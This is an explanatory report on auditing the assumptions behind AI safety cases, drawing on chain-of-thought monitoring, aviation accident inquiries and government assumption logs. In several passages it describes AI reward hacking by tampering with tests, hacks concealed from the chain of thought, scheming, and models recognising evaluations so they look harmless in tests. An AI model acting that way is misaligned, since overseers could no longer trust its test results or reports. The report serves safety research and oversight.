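# How to make assumption-checking auditable in AI safety cases and research agendas

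## What would let an outsider verify that assumptions were checked?

Developers of the most capable AI models now publish written arguments that those models are safe enough to use, and outside reviewers have started to examine the arguments. Each argument relies on assumptions, which are statements its writers do not prove. If an assumption is false and nobody notices, the conclusion can be wrong even when the rest of the reasoning is careful. To find false assumptions in time, safety engineers, psychologists and AI researchers have devised procedures in which a team maintains a list of assumptions, answers set questions in writing, imagines that its plan has failed, or assigns reviewers to attack the argument. An outsider who wants to rely on the result needs to be able to tell whether anyone carried out the procedure and whether it was any good.

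One example of an assumption is that *the developer did not train the model's chain of thought to look good*. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually train it by reward. The model attempts a task, a program or a second model (the reward function) scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Sometimes a model scores well by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, shows a model doing this on a real repair task, which the researchers could see because the model's chain of thought revealed it.

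Suppose a developer argues that a model is probably not planning sabotage because it would have to write down some of the plan in its chain of thought, and an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought on every task has found no such plans. The model would have to write down some of the plan only if the chain of thought reflects its reasoning, and researchers at Anthropic have written that there is no specific reason why it must. If the reward function also penalised incriminating passages in the chain of thought, training would favour a model that leaves them out. The monitor would then find nothing whether or not the model misbehaves.

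Google has measured this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the chain of thought rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by a relative 26%, while hacking-related vocabulary fell by 61%. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scorer, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate. A chain of thought that didn't mention hacking therefore became weaker evidence of an honest attempt when the scorer could see the reasoning. If honest solutions never mention hacking, such a chain of thought was about nine times as likely from an honest attempt as from a hack at the start of the run (1/0.112), but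 less than three times as likely at the end (1/0.364).

### Where assumptions sit in a safety case

The formal version of such an argument is a *safety case*: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. (*Assurance case* is the broader term, covering arguments about any property, such as security.) According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of showing that a plant followed set design rules, and safety cases emerged as the alternative. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide, treating the system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In the older industries, a safety case is also a living document, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments*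 (2026) describes as running from the start of development until the operator retires the system. The *risk reports* that some AI developers publish about their models are similar in form to safety cases.

Engineers often lay out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim might be that a model poses no unacceptable risk of sabotage when staff use it inside the company. Narrower claims support it, such as the claim that a monitor would catch a plan for sabotage. The evidence might include the monitor's test results, and the arguments explain why the evidence is enough to support each claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example about a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. Each step in the example also has a *warrant*, which states what the step depends on, and separate entries record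 *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim.

Buhl and colleagues instead put assumptions under the scope of the case, as conditions for the whole argument to hold. Their sketch allows for the improvement expected over one year in the tools and prompts around a model. Once actual improvement reaches that amount, the developer must write a new case. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) similarly closes with the conditions under which its argument would extend to later models. If an assumption under scope stops holding, the whole case lapses, whereas the chain-of-thought assumption supports a single inference several levels down, and a reviewer who read only the scope section would miss it.

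Often the assumption isn't written down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' safety policies, gave one company 50% on this point because the company acknowledged that safety cases need many assumptions but didn't say which. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is better in format, with about three pages headed "Key assumptions" in its assessment of loss-of-control risk.

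A *load-bearing* assumption is one that, if false, would change the argument's conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the term in 2025 for the statements it asked Anthropic to confirm in writing. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also asked Anthropic to say more clearly which evidence was critical, meaning that a different result would overturn the conclusion. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 partly does this. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic concedes there that many of its claims would fail if its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, were false.

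How much a false assumption damages a safety argument depends on how much the argument relies on it. When Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally let reward functions see some chains of thought, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised the company sharply, but added that Anthropic's case for low risk did not then rely much on readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that makes chains of thought more useful to monitors, including chains that earlier training had degraded. A developer that used it would have trained the chain of thought on purpose, but its monitoring might improve as a result. The sabotage argument depends on the chain of thought still revealing misbehaviour, and "We did not train it" is an easier-to-check but imperfect proxy for that.

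A *research agenda*, meaning a stated programme of research with reasons to expect that it will make AI systems safer, rests on assumptions in the same way. Its top claim is that the work will reduce some danger if it succeeds. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) is one such agenda, and it depends on developers being able to keep reasoning readable as models improve. The roadmap describes its list of training pressures that could push models towards unreadable reasoning as probably incomplete, and researchers have tested few of the proposed remedies. If an assumption is false, researchers can work on the wrong problem for years, even though the mistake may not lead anyone to release a dangerous model. There may also be no release date by which someone has to check the assumption.

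### From self-criticism to a procedure

Telling a team to question its assumptions is good advice, but it leaves nothing to inspect afterwards. An outsider can't tell whether the team spent a week on it, five minutes, or no time at all.

After the chain-of-thought incidents, Redwood Research proposed pulling 100 random samples of the exact input that the reward function receives and looking for reasoning text in them. Anthropic had reported that the error exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for its Claude Mythos Preview model. At that rate, the check would miss the problem about once in 4,000 tries. An earlier leak had affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would catch it at most about 1% of the time. A 95% chance of catching a leak at that rate would take about 30,000 samples. For rare leaks, Redwood suggests an automated test that alters the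 chain of thought, leaves the rest of the episode alone, and checks whether the score changes. It guesses that a reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Because the procedure is specified, anyone can dispute these numbers.

The five tests below show whether an outsider can audit a check or has to take it on trust. They are working tests for this report, not an official standard.

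1. **There is a dated record from before the decision.** Once a company has released a model, whoever writes up the check knows which answer is convenient. Dates also tie a review to a text: METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, and set out how its two reviews differ.

2. **The statement is specific enough to be false.** "The chain of thought is trustworthy" fails this test. "No reward function received the chain of thought as input in any training episode" passes. Precision has a price, because *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that rewarding only the final answer can still put pressure on the reasoning, since largely the same parts of the model may produce both. The precise statement could be true and the reasoning still misleading, so a good record needs a second entry for indirect pressure.

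3. **A named checker declares their independence, or the lack of it.** Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from the industry. Partial dependence is tolerable if readers know about it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had the right to review its 2025 text before publication, and that Anthropic changed nothing.

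4. **The record gives the outcome, including what the developer changed.** Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, dated April 7, opens with a list of corrections made three days later. One of them clarifies that Anthropic's attack tests had covered one key component of its monitoring system rather than the full system. A reader of the first version could easily have come away with more confidence than the tests supported.

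5. **An outsider can repeat the check or sample it.** For the chain-of-thought assumption that means access to logged reward inputs, or at least to a random draw from them. Access of a related kind does exist: for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. Few companies will show such material to the public, so the outsider will usually be an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else will be relying on the auditor.

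### Three things an auditor might verify

Suppose a developer says that it ran the 100-sample check and found nothing. A log with dates, sample numbers and a name would mostly establish that the check took place. It is harder to verify that someone did it competently. An auditor would need to know whether the samples were random, whether they included the end of training, where Redwood suspects that a small leak does more damage, and whether the person checking knew that reasoning text in the reward input was a fault. Redwood thinks that miscommunication on this last point may have contributed to the problem at Anthropic.

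Published detail about method helps readers judge whether a review was a serious effort. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of covertly pursuing its own goals, reports that six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and describes the steps they followed.

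The paperwork from a single review can't show whether the checking method catches errors. A company could pass all five tests with a procedure that never finds anything. Brundage and colleagues warn of this when they say that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They also grade audits on four levels, by how much the auditor takes on trust from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels infeasible for now. Outsiders therefore still rely partly on the developer's word, even for whether a check took place.

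### Ranking the evidence that checks catch errors

The best evidence comes from planted errors. Someone inserts known flaws into a document or system, and the experimenter counts how many are found by reviewers who don't know where they are. Because the total is known, this gives a miss rate more directly than any other kind of evidence. The weakness is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Anthropic trained a model to misbehave in a particular way and reported that its auditors found the problem. METR replied that this was unsurprising because the behaviour was so broad and easily triggered, and that the result was little evidence about subtle or rare faults. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of bad model behaviour, but dropped the idea because those behaviours did not closely match the ones the monitors were meant to detect.

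In a *controlled comparison*, some teams review with a checklist and similar teams review without one, ideally assigned at random. This can show that the checklist adds something to ordinary diligence, but it won't reveal a flaw that both groups miss. A study that plants errors and also compares groups is better than either design alone.

*Errors found that changed a document* rank below these. When METR asked for details about training pressure on the chain of thought, Anthropic looked again, found that its first answer of "negligible" might be wrong, and revised parts of its report. This documented correction shows that the method can catch an error, but not how many others it missed. Some changes only affect wording, so it also matters whether the correction touched an assumption the argument depends on.

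*Errors that surfaced only later* are weaker evidence that the checks catch errors, because they document misses, but they do set a minimum on how much the checks let through. In the August 2026 figures that thezvi quotes, 5.1% of training episodes were affected for Mythos Preview, down from the 8% reported in April, but there were also leaks in Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that it had believed almost all the sources were gone, then found more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) covers another case from the same risk report. For eleven months, software meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. According to thezvi, an "internal use" label on the traffic switched the filters off, and about 50,000 people were involved.

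*Practitioners' own reports* rank last. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence on whether they are. People who have spent months on a safety case can judge with some authority whether it improved their thinking, but they are badly placed to know what it missed.

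## How have false assumptions passed safety review in other industries?

Accident inquiries give the most detailed account of how checking fails. After a crash, investigators can read hazard lists, test plans and sign-off records that outsiders normally never see, and they have a good idea which assumption was false. But an inquiry into one crash can't show how many other false assumptions the same reviewers caught. In the case of the Nimrod aircraft, the independent adviser signed off the work without reading it. The false assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX case passed review even though engineers had written it down and tested it.

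### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling. According to the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a military manual on safety cases, there is at least an even chance that no part of the aircraft had failed. The danger came from the design, which combined a hot-air pipe fitted in about 1969, a further hot duct fitted in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment fitted in about 1989.

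British rules made safety cases mandatory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the defence ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books.

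The review's executive summary, reposted by Parallel Project Training as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is some evidence of safety, but the aircraft had flown in its final design for only about twelve of those years when work on the safety case began, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated from about 1989. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the RAF had also begun using the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s.

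The Nimrod safety case listed the fatal hazard as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's project team, which had assigned a relatively junior person to manage the safety case, then rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable" and should have graded it higher. The air crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base did not help draw up the case, and Haddon-Cave found that very few of them knew it existed.

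An auditor could have found much of this with no knowledge of aircraft. The record's hazard list gave a status for each entry, so anyone could have counted the open ones. An auditor who asked QinetiQ for its notes on the BAE reports would have found that it had no substantial ones. The "Tolerable" rating was harder to challenge, but an auditor could have asked what data supported it. *XV230 Chapter 13*, a chapter of the review, reports that nobody monitored trends in fuel leaks or analyzed past duct failures. A hot duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, and the review's summary calls this a missed "wake up call". An auditor who asked for the figures behind "improbable" would probably have learned that nobody had calculated them.

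Ordinary audits were unlikely to check the assumptions in the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave complains that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance. He also quotes a former railway inspector who told the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The Nimrod file had dates, signatures and a nominally independent adviser, which are most of what a process audit checks.

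Britain's military regulator now wants each air system's safety case to be independently assured by someone free of undue commercial, peer or rank pressure, but it lets the owner of the case choose that person. The manual that sets this out also lists faults that the Health and Safety Executive, the civilian regulator, has found in poor safety cases. The second is "unjustified and implicit assumptions".

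### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concerns two 737 MAX crashes: Lion Air flight 610, which killed 189 people in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 in March 2019.

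Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, it added software called MCAS, which moved the stabilizer (the adjustable horizontal tail surface) to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors was enough to trigger it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. One sensor read about 20° higher than the other on the Lion Air flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian one, and MCAS activated on both flights when it shouldn't have.

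In its *functional hazard assessment*, the step in which a manufacturer classifies how serious each failure would be, Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". This classification relied on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the controls and follow the procedure they had memorised. The "major" class then determined the safety requirements that Boeing had to show the supporting systems met, so the standard for hardware and software depended on assumptions about pilots.

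Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, not only for MCAS, and they matched FAA guidance, which stated that "the pilot will take immediate action". A reviewer who compared Boeing's assumptions with the guidance would have found nothing wrong. But the guidance was itself an assumption, so the match was not evidence of how pilots would respond.

In an engineering simulator, Boeing made the stabilizer move at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would command, and assessed how pilots responded. It told the NTSB that it was evaluating their response to the movement, whatever the cause. But in the accidents, the sensor failure also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. Boeing simulated none of these. According to HeraldNet, the pilots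 were highly trained test pilots who faced a single alert. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it had pilots evaluate the hazard in a simulator again and left its hazard classification unchanged.

The NTSB compared Boeing's assumptions about pilot response with what happened on the two flights that crashed and on the Lion Air flight just before the first crash, when a different crew had the same sensor fault on the same aircraft. That crew eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. On the next flight, the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the crew lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the electric trim too, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

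Boeing's documentation was much better than the Nimrod's, with written assumptions, a classification that depended on them and a test with a known set-up. An auditor could have found the gap by asking which faults could trigger MCAS, what else each fault would do in the cockpit, and whether the pilots in the simulator had seen those effects. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed left out the additional alerts, so the auditor would have had to learn about them from engineers who knew the sensors. The missing test was a simulated sensor failure with all its effects, preferably with ordinary airline crews.

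The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They include "robust tools and methods" for validating assumptions about how pilots handle dangerous failures, and design changes that limit the harm when pilots don't behave as the manufacturer assumed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Better validation makes it more likely that someone will find a false assumption, while a more tolerant design makes safety depend less on the assumption being true. The findings were preliminary, and the board's chairman stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

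Tests of AI monitors can have the same gap. Suppose researchers paste a harmful action into an otherwise ordinary transcript and the monitor flags it. The test leaves out whatever would make a model take that action. A model with a reason to sabotage its task might also write the rest of the transcript differently, for example by giving the action a plausible excuse.

### The charge of confirmation bias

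*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in complex systems, cited it in a 2011 argument against safety cases. A team whose task is to argue that a system is safe has a reason to collect reassuring evidence and stop there. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about the military safety cases he examined, calling them "self-fulfilling" because they were written to argue that an aircraft was safe rather than to find out what might make it unsafe.

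In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply from the University of York, where researchers did much of the early work on safety cases. They reject some of the criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever produce a safety case at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. They also point out that hardly any safety activity has good evidence behind it, and that safety cases should be compared with whatever else a company would do with the same money, such as following detailed prescriptive standards.

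"Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?" finds little evidence on whether safety cases work. The main review of the question relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and the paper describes accounts of successful large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The crisis in the title is one of legitimacy, which the field could face if it can't produce better evidence. The paper argues that an experiment on a real project would mean paying for the safety work twice, which senior managers would be unlikely to approve. It proposes observing how engineers actually use safety cases and testing rival explanations against those observations, including explanations on which safety cases do harm.

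The Nimrod and 737 MAX crashes also leave open whether safety cases make confirmation bias worse. The Nimrod fits Leveson's charge well, but much of what went wrong there was plain neglect, and a less biased format would not have helped an adviser who didn't read the reports. The 737 MAX went through American certification, in which a manufacturer has to show compliance with regulations but doesn't have to write a British-style safety case. Boeing's simulator test still left out the conditions most likely to show its assumption false, which is what confirmation bias would produce. So the bias is a problem for safety cases but isn't unique to them.

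The way people write the argument down might matter too. Many safety cases use *goal structuring notation*, which lays out the claims, arguments and evidence as a diagram. Haddon-Cave has seen diagrams yards long and warns that complexity can give false comfort. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) tested experimentally whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure. Hobbs also makes a stronger claim than the York researchers, writing that earlier work has shown it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

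Hobbs's experiment measured the structure of the argument, which is only a proxy for what a safety engineer wants to know. People using two different notations could build differently structured arguments that miss the same hazard, or similar arguments, one of which makes a gap easier to see. Researchers have also counted fallacies in three industrial safety cases, but counting flaws in finished documents can't separate the notation's effect from the writers' skill. A more direct experiment would plant a false assumption and assign the notation at random.

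### What safety engineers find missing from AI safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan object most to safety arguments that start only after a model is built. In much of the AI work they surveyed, the developer finishes a model, tests it, finds no dangerous behaviour and concludes that it is safe to release. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would include what the developer removed from the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, or how it weighed a new architecture that performs better but makes the chain of thought harder to read.

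Anthropic's accidental exposure of chains of thought to its reward functions supports their case, because the fault was in the training process and tests on the finished model would not necessarily have revealed it.

They also find too little of the working material that normally supports a safety case. Safety engineers list hazards, then try to eliminate each one or, if they can't, make it less likely or less severe. Some risk always remains, and a named *risk owner* decides whether to accept this residual risk or spend more on reducing it. A *hazard log* records all this. One of their examples is a training method tested by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The two companies reported that it cut the rate of scheming (covert pursuit of a model's own goals) from over 10% to under 1%. In a conventional safety case, someone would have to accept responsibility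 for the remaining risk.

One of their smaller criticisms is that a published sketch of an AI safety case uses only test evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. A reader would expect that argument to state the assumptions, for instance that the tests were hard enough and that the model was trying. Without it, a reviewer has no stated assumptions to challenge.

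Their remedies are sensible, but the aviation cases show their limits. The Nimrod had a hazard list, risk categories and a team responsible for accepting risks, and none of these stopped the fatal hazard. Boeing analysed hazards during development, as the three recommend, and revisited the analysis when the design changed. A hazard log gives an auditor something to read, which most of the AI sketches do not, but it helps only if someone competent reads it and can act on what they find.

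*Clear, Compelling Arguments* is mostly about research papers and sketches, and it acknowledges that some of these, including the one by Buhl and colleagues, do discuss evidence from across a system's life. According to the paper, many quantitative methods from other industries will work poorly on systems as unpredictable as large AI models, and nobody has settled which hazards an AI safety case should cover.

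### Will safety cases change what AI companies do?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether any of this would affect a company's decisions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who is sceptical, shares Leveson's worry that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about the risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect such evidence throughout development, and that his criticism applies to the narrower version AI researchers have adopted.

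That answers only part of the objection. Greenblatt also expects safety cases to have a fairly small effect on company behaviour, particularly at the less responsible companies. He doubts that a company would voluntarily slow down because it couldn't make a strong case. He also worries that, for some tests, companies would include reassuring results in a safety case but wouldn't change their plans if the results were alarming. Better hazard logs don't help with that. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, thinks the field spends too much time on scenarios in which companies make serious sacrifices for safety.

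Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early and influential framework for AI safety cases, thinks safety cases are valuable mostly because they clarify thinking. Working on them made him take seriously failures that are too rare to show up in tests but common enough to happen in use. He thinks publishing a full safety case isn't worth the work for now, and prefers risk reports, which don't have to prove that the model is safe. After the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave similarly recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them.

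Supporters of safety cases answer that a developer who wants to release a possibly dangerous model should have to explain why it is safe enough. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can enforce that requirement. Under the British military rules, the regulator reviews and formally accepts the safety case before an aircraft goes onto the active register, so a weak argument can keep it on the ground. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are mostly talking about companies that write the argument, judge it and make the release decision themselves. Safety cases in the older industries were used alongside regulators with the power to refuse approval, so their record there is a poor guide to how well they would work without such a regulator.

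## What should an assumption register contain, and how can it be audited?

An *assumption register* is a list of the assumptions behind an argument, which a team keeps up to date for as long as anyone relies on the argument. Each entry gives the assumption, its owner, the evidence for it, its current status and the conditions that would show it to be false. A hazard log instead records what could go wrong with the system itself. For Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately to MCAS, a good register entry would have listed the cockpit alerts missing from the simulator test as an open question. But Boeing could also have written "confirmed in simulator" without mentioning the missing alerts.

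### Assumption logs in the British government

In 2012, the British government's competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line collapsed. Errors in financial models (calculations of costs or demand, not AI systems) had contributed to bidders receiving incorrect information, according to *Financial modelling in government* (2022) by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. In response, the Treasury reviewed how departments build and check their models, and a working group then wrote *The Aqua Book*, the UK government's manual for analysts. Its first edition, published in 2015, called for clear documentation of every model and a way for analysts to raise concerns.

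The current edition of the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) defines an *assumptions log*. The log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. In the manual, "should" means that a department either complies or explains why it didn't. "Shall" is reserved for strict requirements, one of which is that the person who formally checks an analysis must not be the person who did it, even when the work is quick and simple.

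Quantifying an assumption's effect shows whether a conclusion depends on it. In a spreadsheet, an analyst can change one number and see how much the result changes. An AI safety case has no formula to recalculate, so its writers have to trace by hand which conclusions would fail if an assumption were false. They have good reason to record what they find, because it is easier to dispute than a spreadsheet's result.

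The NAO's 2022 audit, which predates the current edition, looked closely at 12 models in four departments. Some teams tested their updated assumptions with outside stakeholders or routinely compared forecasts with what happened. Other models had backlogs in updating assumptions and gaps in the supporting evidence. The checker usually worked in the same team as the analyst. The NAO couldn't identify any single body responsible for ensuring departments followed the guidance.

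Departments had 962 "business-critical" models on their central lists, but only nine of the 17 departments surveyed had published a list since 2013, and only four of those lists had been updated since January 2017. The NAO found no public information for 45 of the 75 models it sampled, so an outsider who wanted to check the assumptions in one of those 45 would have had trouble learning that the model existed.

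The National Audit Office (NAO) describes a programme to reorganise the defence ministry's land and buildings. The programme's early forecasts relied on assumptions that proved unachievable, and expected savings fell by 73% from 2016. *What Makes a Quality Model* (2022), a set of NAO slides for analysts, lists unrealistic assumptions and optimism bias among the common weaknesses that the NAO finds in its audits.

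### Deciding which assumptions to watch

A complete log of a large project's assumptions could run to hundreds of entries, most of which won't matter. RAND, an American research institute, developed a way to choose among assumptions to help the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the organisation's plans, and vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false. Dewar's later book of the same name concentrates on "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions".

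For each such assumption, the planners then define *signposts*, which are events or thresholds showing that the assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. They also choose *shaping actions* to keep the assumption true (or to make it fail, if failure would be welcome) and *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure. For example, one assumption might be that a model's chain of thought reveals its misbehaviour. A signpost might be a rise in the share of known reward hacks that the chain of thought doesn't mention. Keeping the chain of thought out of reward functions would be a shaping action. Building a second monitor that reads only the model's actions would be a hedging action, because it would still work if the chain of thought became misleading.

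Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedges by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and working out what the organisation would need there. They also warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and not "the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead". An enemy could fake the signposts an army watches, and an AI model could do the same in a test of whether it is deceptive.

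### Connecting the entry to the argument and to operation

An assumption log kept in a separate file can stop matching the argument it supports. Goal structuring notation, the diagram format for safety cases, helps prevent this by attaching each assumption, drawn as an oval marked "A", to the claim or reasoning step that relies on it. A reader can then see which part of the argument would be affected if the assumption were false. The notation's standard treats an assumption as a statement the writer has deliberately left unsupported. The oval doesn't include an owner, a date or a falsifying condition, so it works best with a reference number that leads to a register entry.

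Someone has to check a diagram or a log to notice that an assumption has failed. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that the American standards organisation UL first issued in 2020, addresses this by linking claims in the safety case to *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with thresholds. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim linked to it is no longer justified, and the company has to investigate and correct the vehicle or the argument.

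Suppose a safety case claims that a car will keep a safe distance from cyclists, on the assumption that its sensors rarely lose track of one for more than half a second. The company could record every loss longer than that on the road and set a limit, for example one per 10,000 kilometres. If the fleet exceeded the limit, the company would know the assumption was false, even if no car had come near a cyclist. This early warning is the main advantage over waiting for accidents, because a company that only counted crashes might go years without learning that its argument was wrong, particularly if the fleet was small or the weather had been good.

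The method depends on choosing a measurement that tracks the assumption. A car's sensor logs show when it lost track of a cyclist, if another sensor or a later frame shows that the cyclist was there. Many assumptions about AI models concern what the model has worked out about its situation, which is harder to measure, and the model may not write it down.

### A worked entry

An alignment test puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave, for instance by sabotaging its task, and counts how often it does. Developers use low counts as evidence that the model will behave well in real use. That evidence is weaker if the model can tell it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that is aware of the evaluation and capable of deception could appear harmless in the test and act differently afterwards (Apollo Research, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute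 (AISI) had already acknowledged this limit in its sabotage tests of earlier Claude models.

The entry below is an illustration, not an actual Anthropic record. It shows what Anthropic might have written before it began testing Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The model does not recognise that it is being tested for alignment. |
| Conclusions that depend on it | Low rates of misbehaviour in alignment tests predict low rates in use. The model is therefore safe enough for staff to use with routine monitoring. |
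| Owner | The head of alignment testing, by name |
| Independent checker | A named outside evaluator with access to the test transcripts |
| Evidence | No results yet for this model. AISI treated evaluation awareness as a limit on its tests of earlier Claude models. |
| Falsifying condition | In more than 5% of alignment-test runs, the model's reasoning or internal activity shows it considering that it may be in a test. |
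| Review date | Before release, every three months after that, and within a week of any new outside measurement |
| Action if false | Stop using low misbehaviour rates as evidence about real use. Restrict the model's permissions until other evidence supports the conclusion. |
| Status | At risk |

The evidence field should include defeaters, which some safety cases record separately, as well as supporting results. The owner should be a person rather than a team, so that an auditor can interview them about why they chose a figure such as 5%.

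The threshold depends on how much error the conclusion can tolerate. Suppose the model misbehaves in a share *m* of test runs and shows evaluation awareness in a share *a*. In the worst case, it would have misbehaved in every aware run if it had believed the situation was real, so its true rate could be as high as *m* + *a*. With 1% misbehaviour and 5% awareness, the ceiling is 6%. A company might accept that for low-stakes work and set a stricter threshold for anything dangerous. The calculation assumes that the tests otherwise resemble real use and that the researchers have detected all the awareness, and neither is certain.

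### Updating the entry in December 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) is based on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). That is far over the 5% threshold. If measured misbehaviour were 1%, the worst-case ceiling would be 97%, so the test result alone would be almost no evidence of how the model behaves when it believes the stakes are real.

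The entry's status should become "False". The conclusions that depend on it should become "Unsupported" rather than "False", because the model may well be safe enough for staff to use, but the developer needs other evidence to say so. The register should keep the old wording, with the date and reason for the change, so that a later reader can see which decisions the company made while it relied on the assumption.

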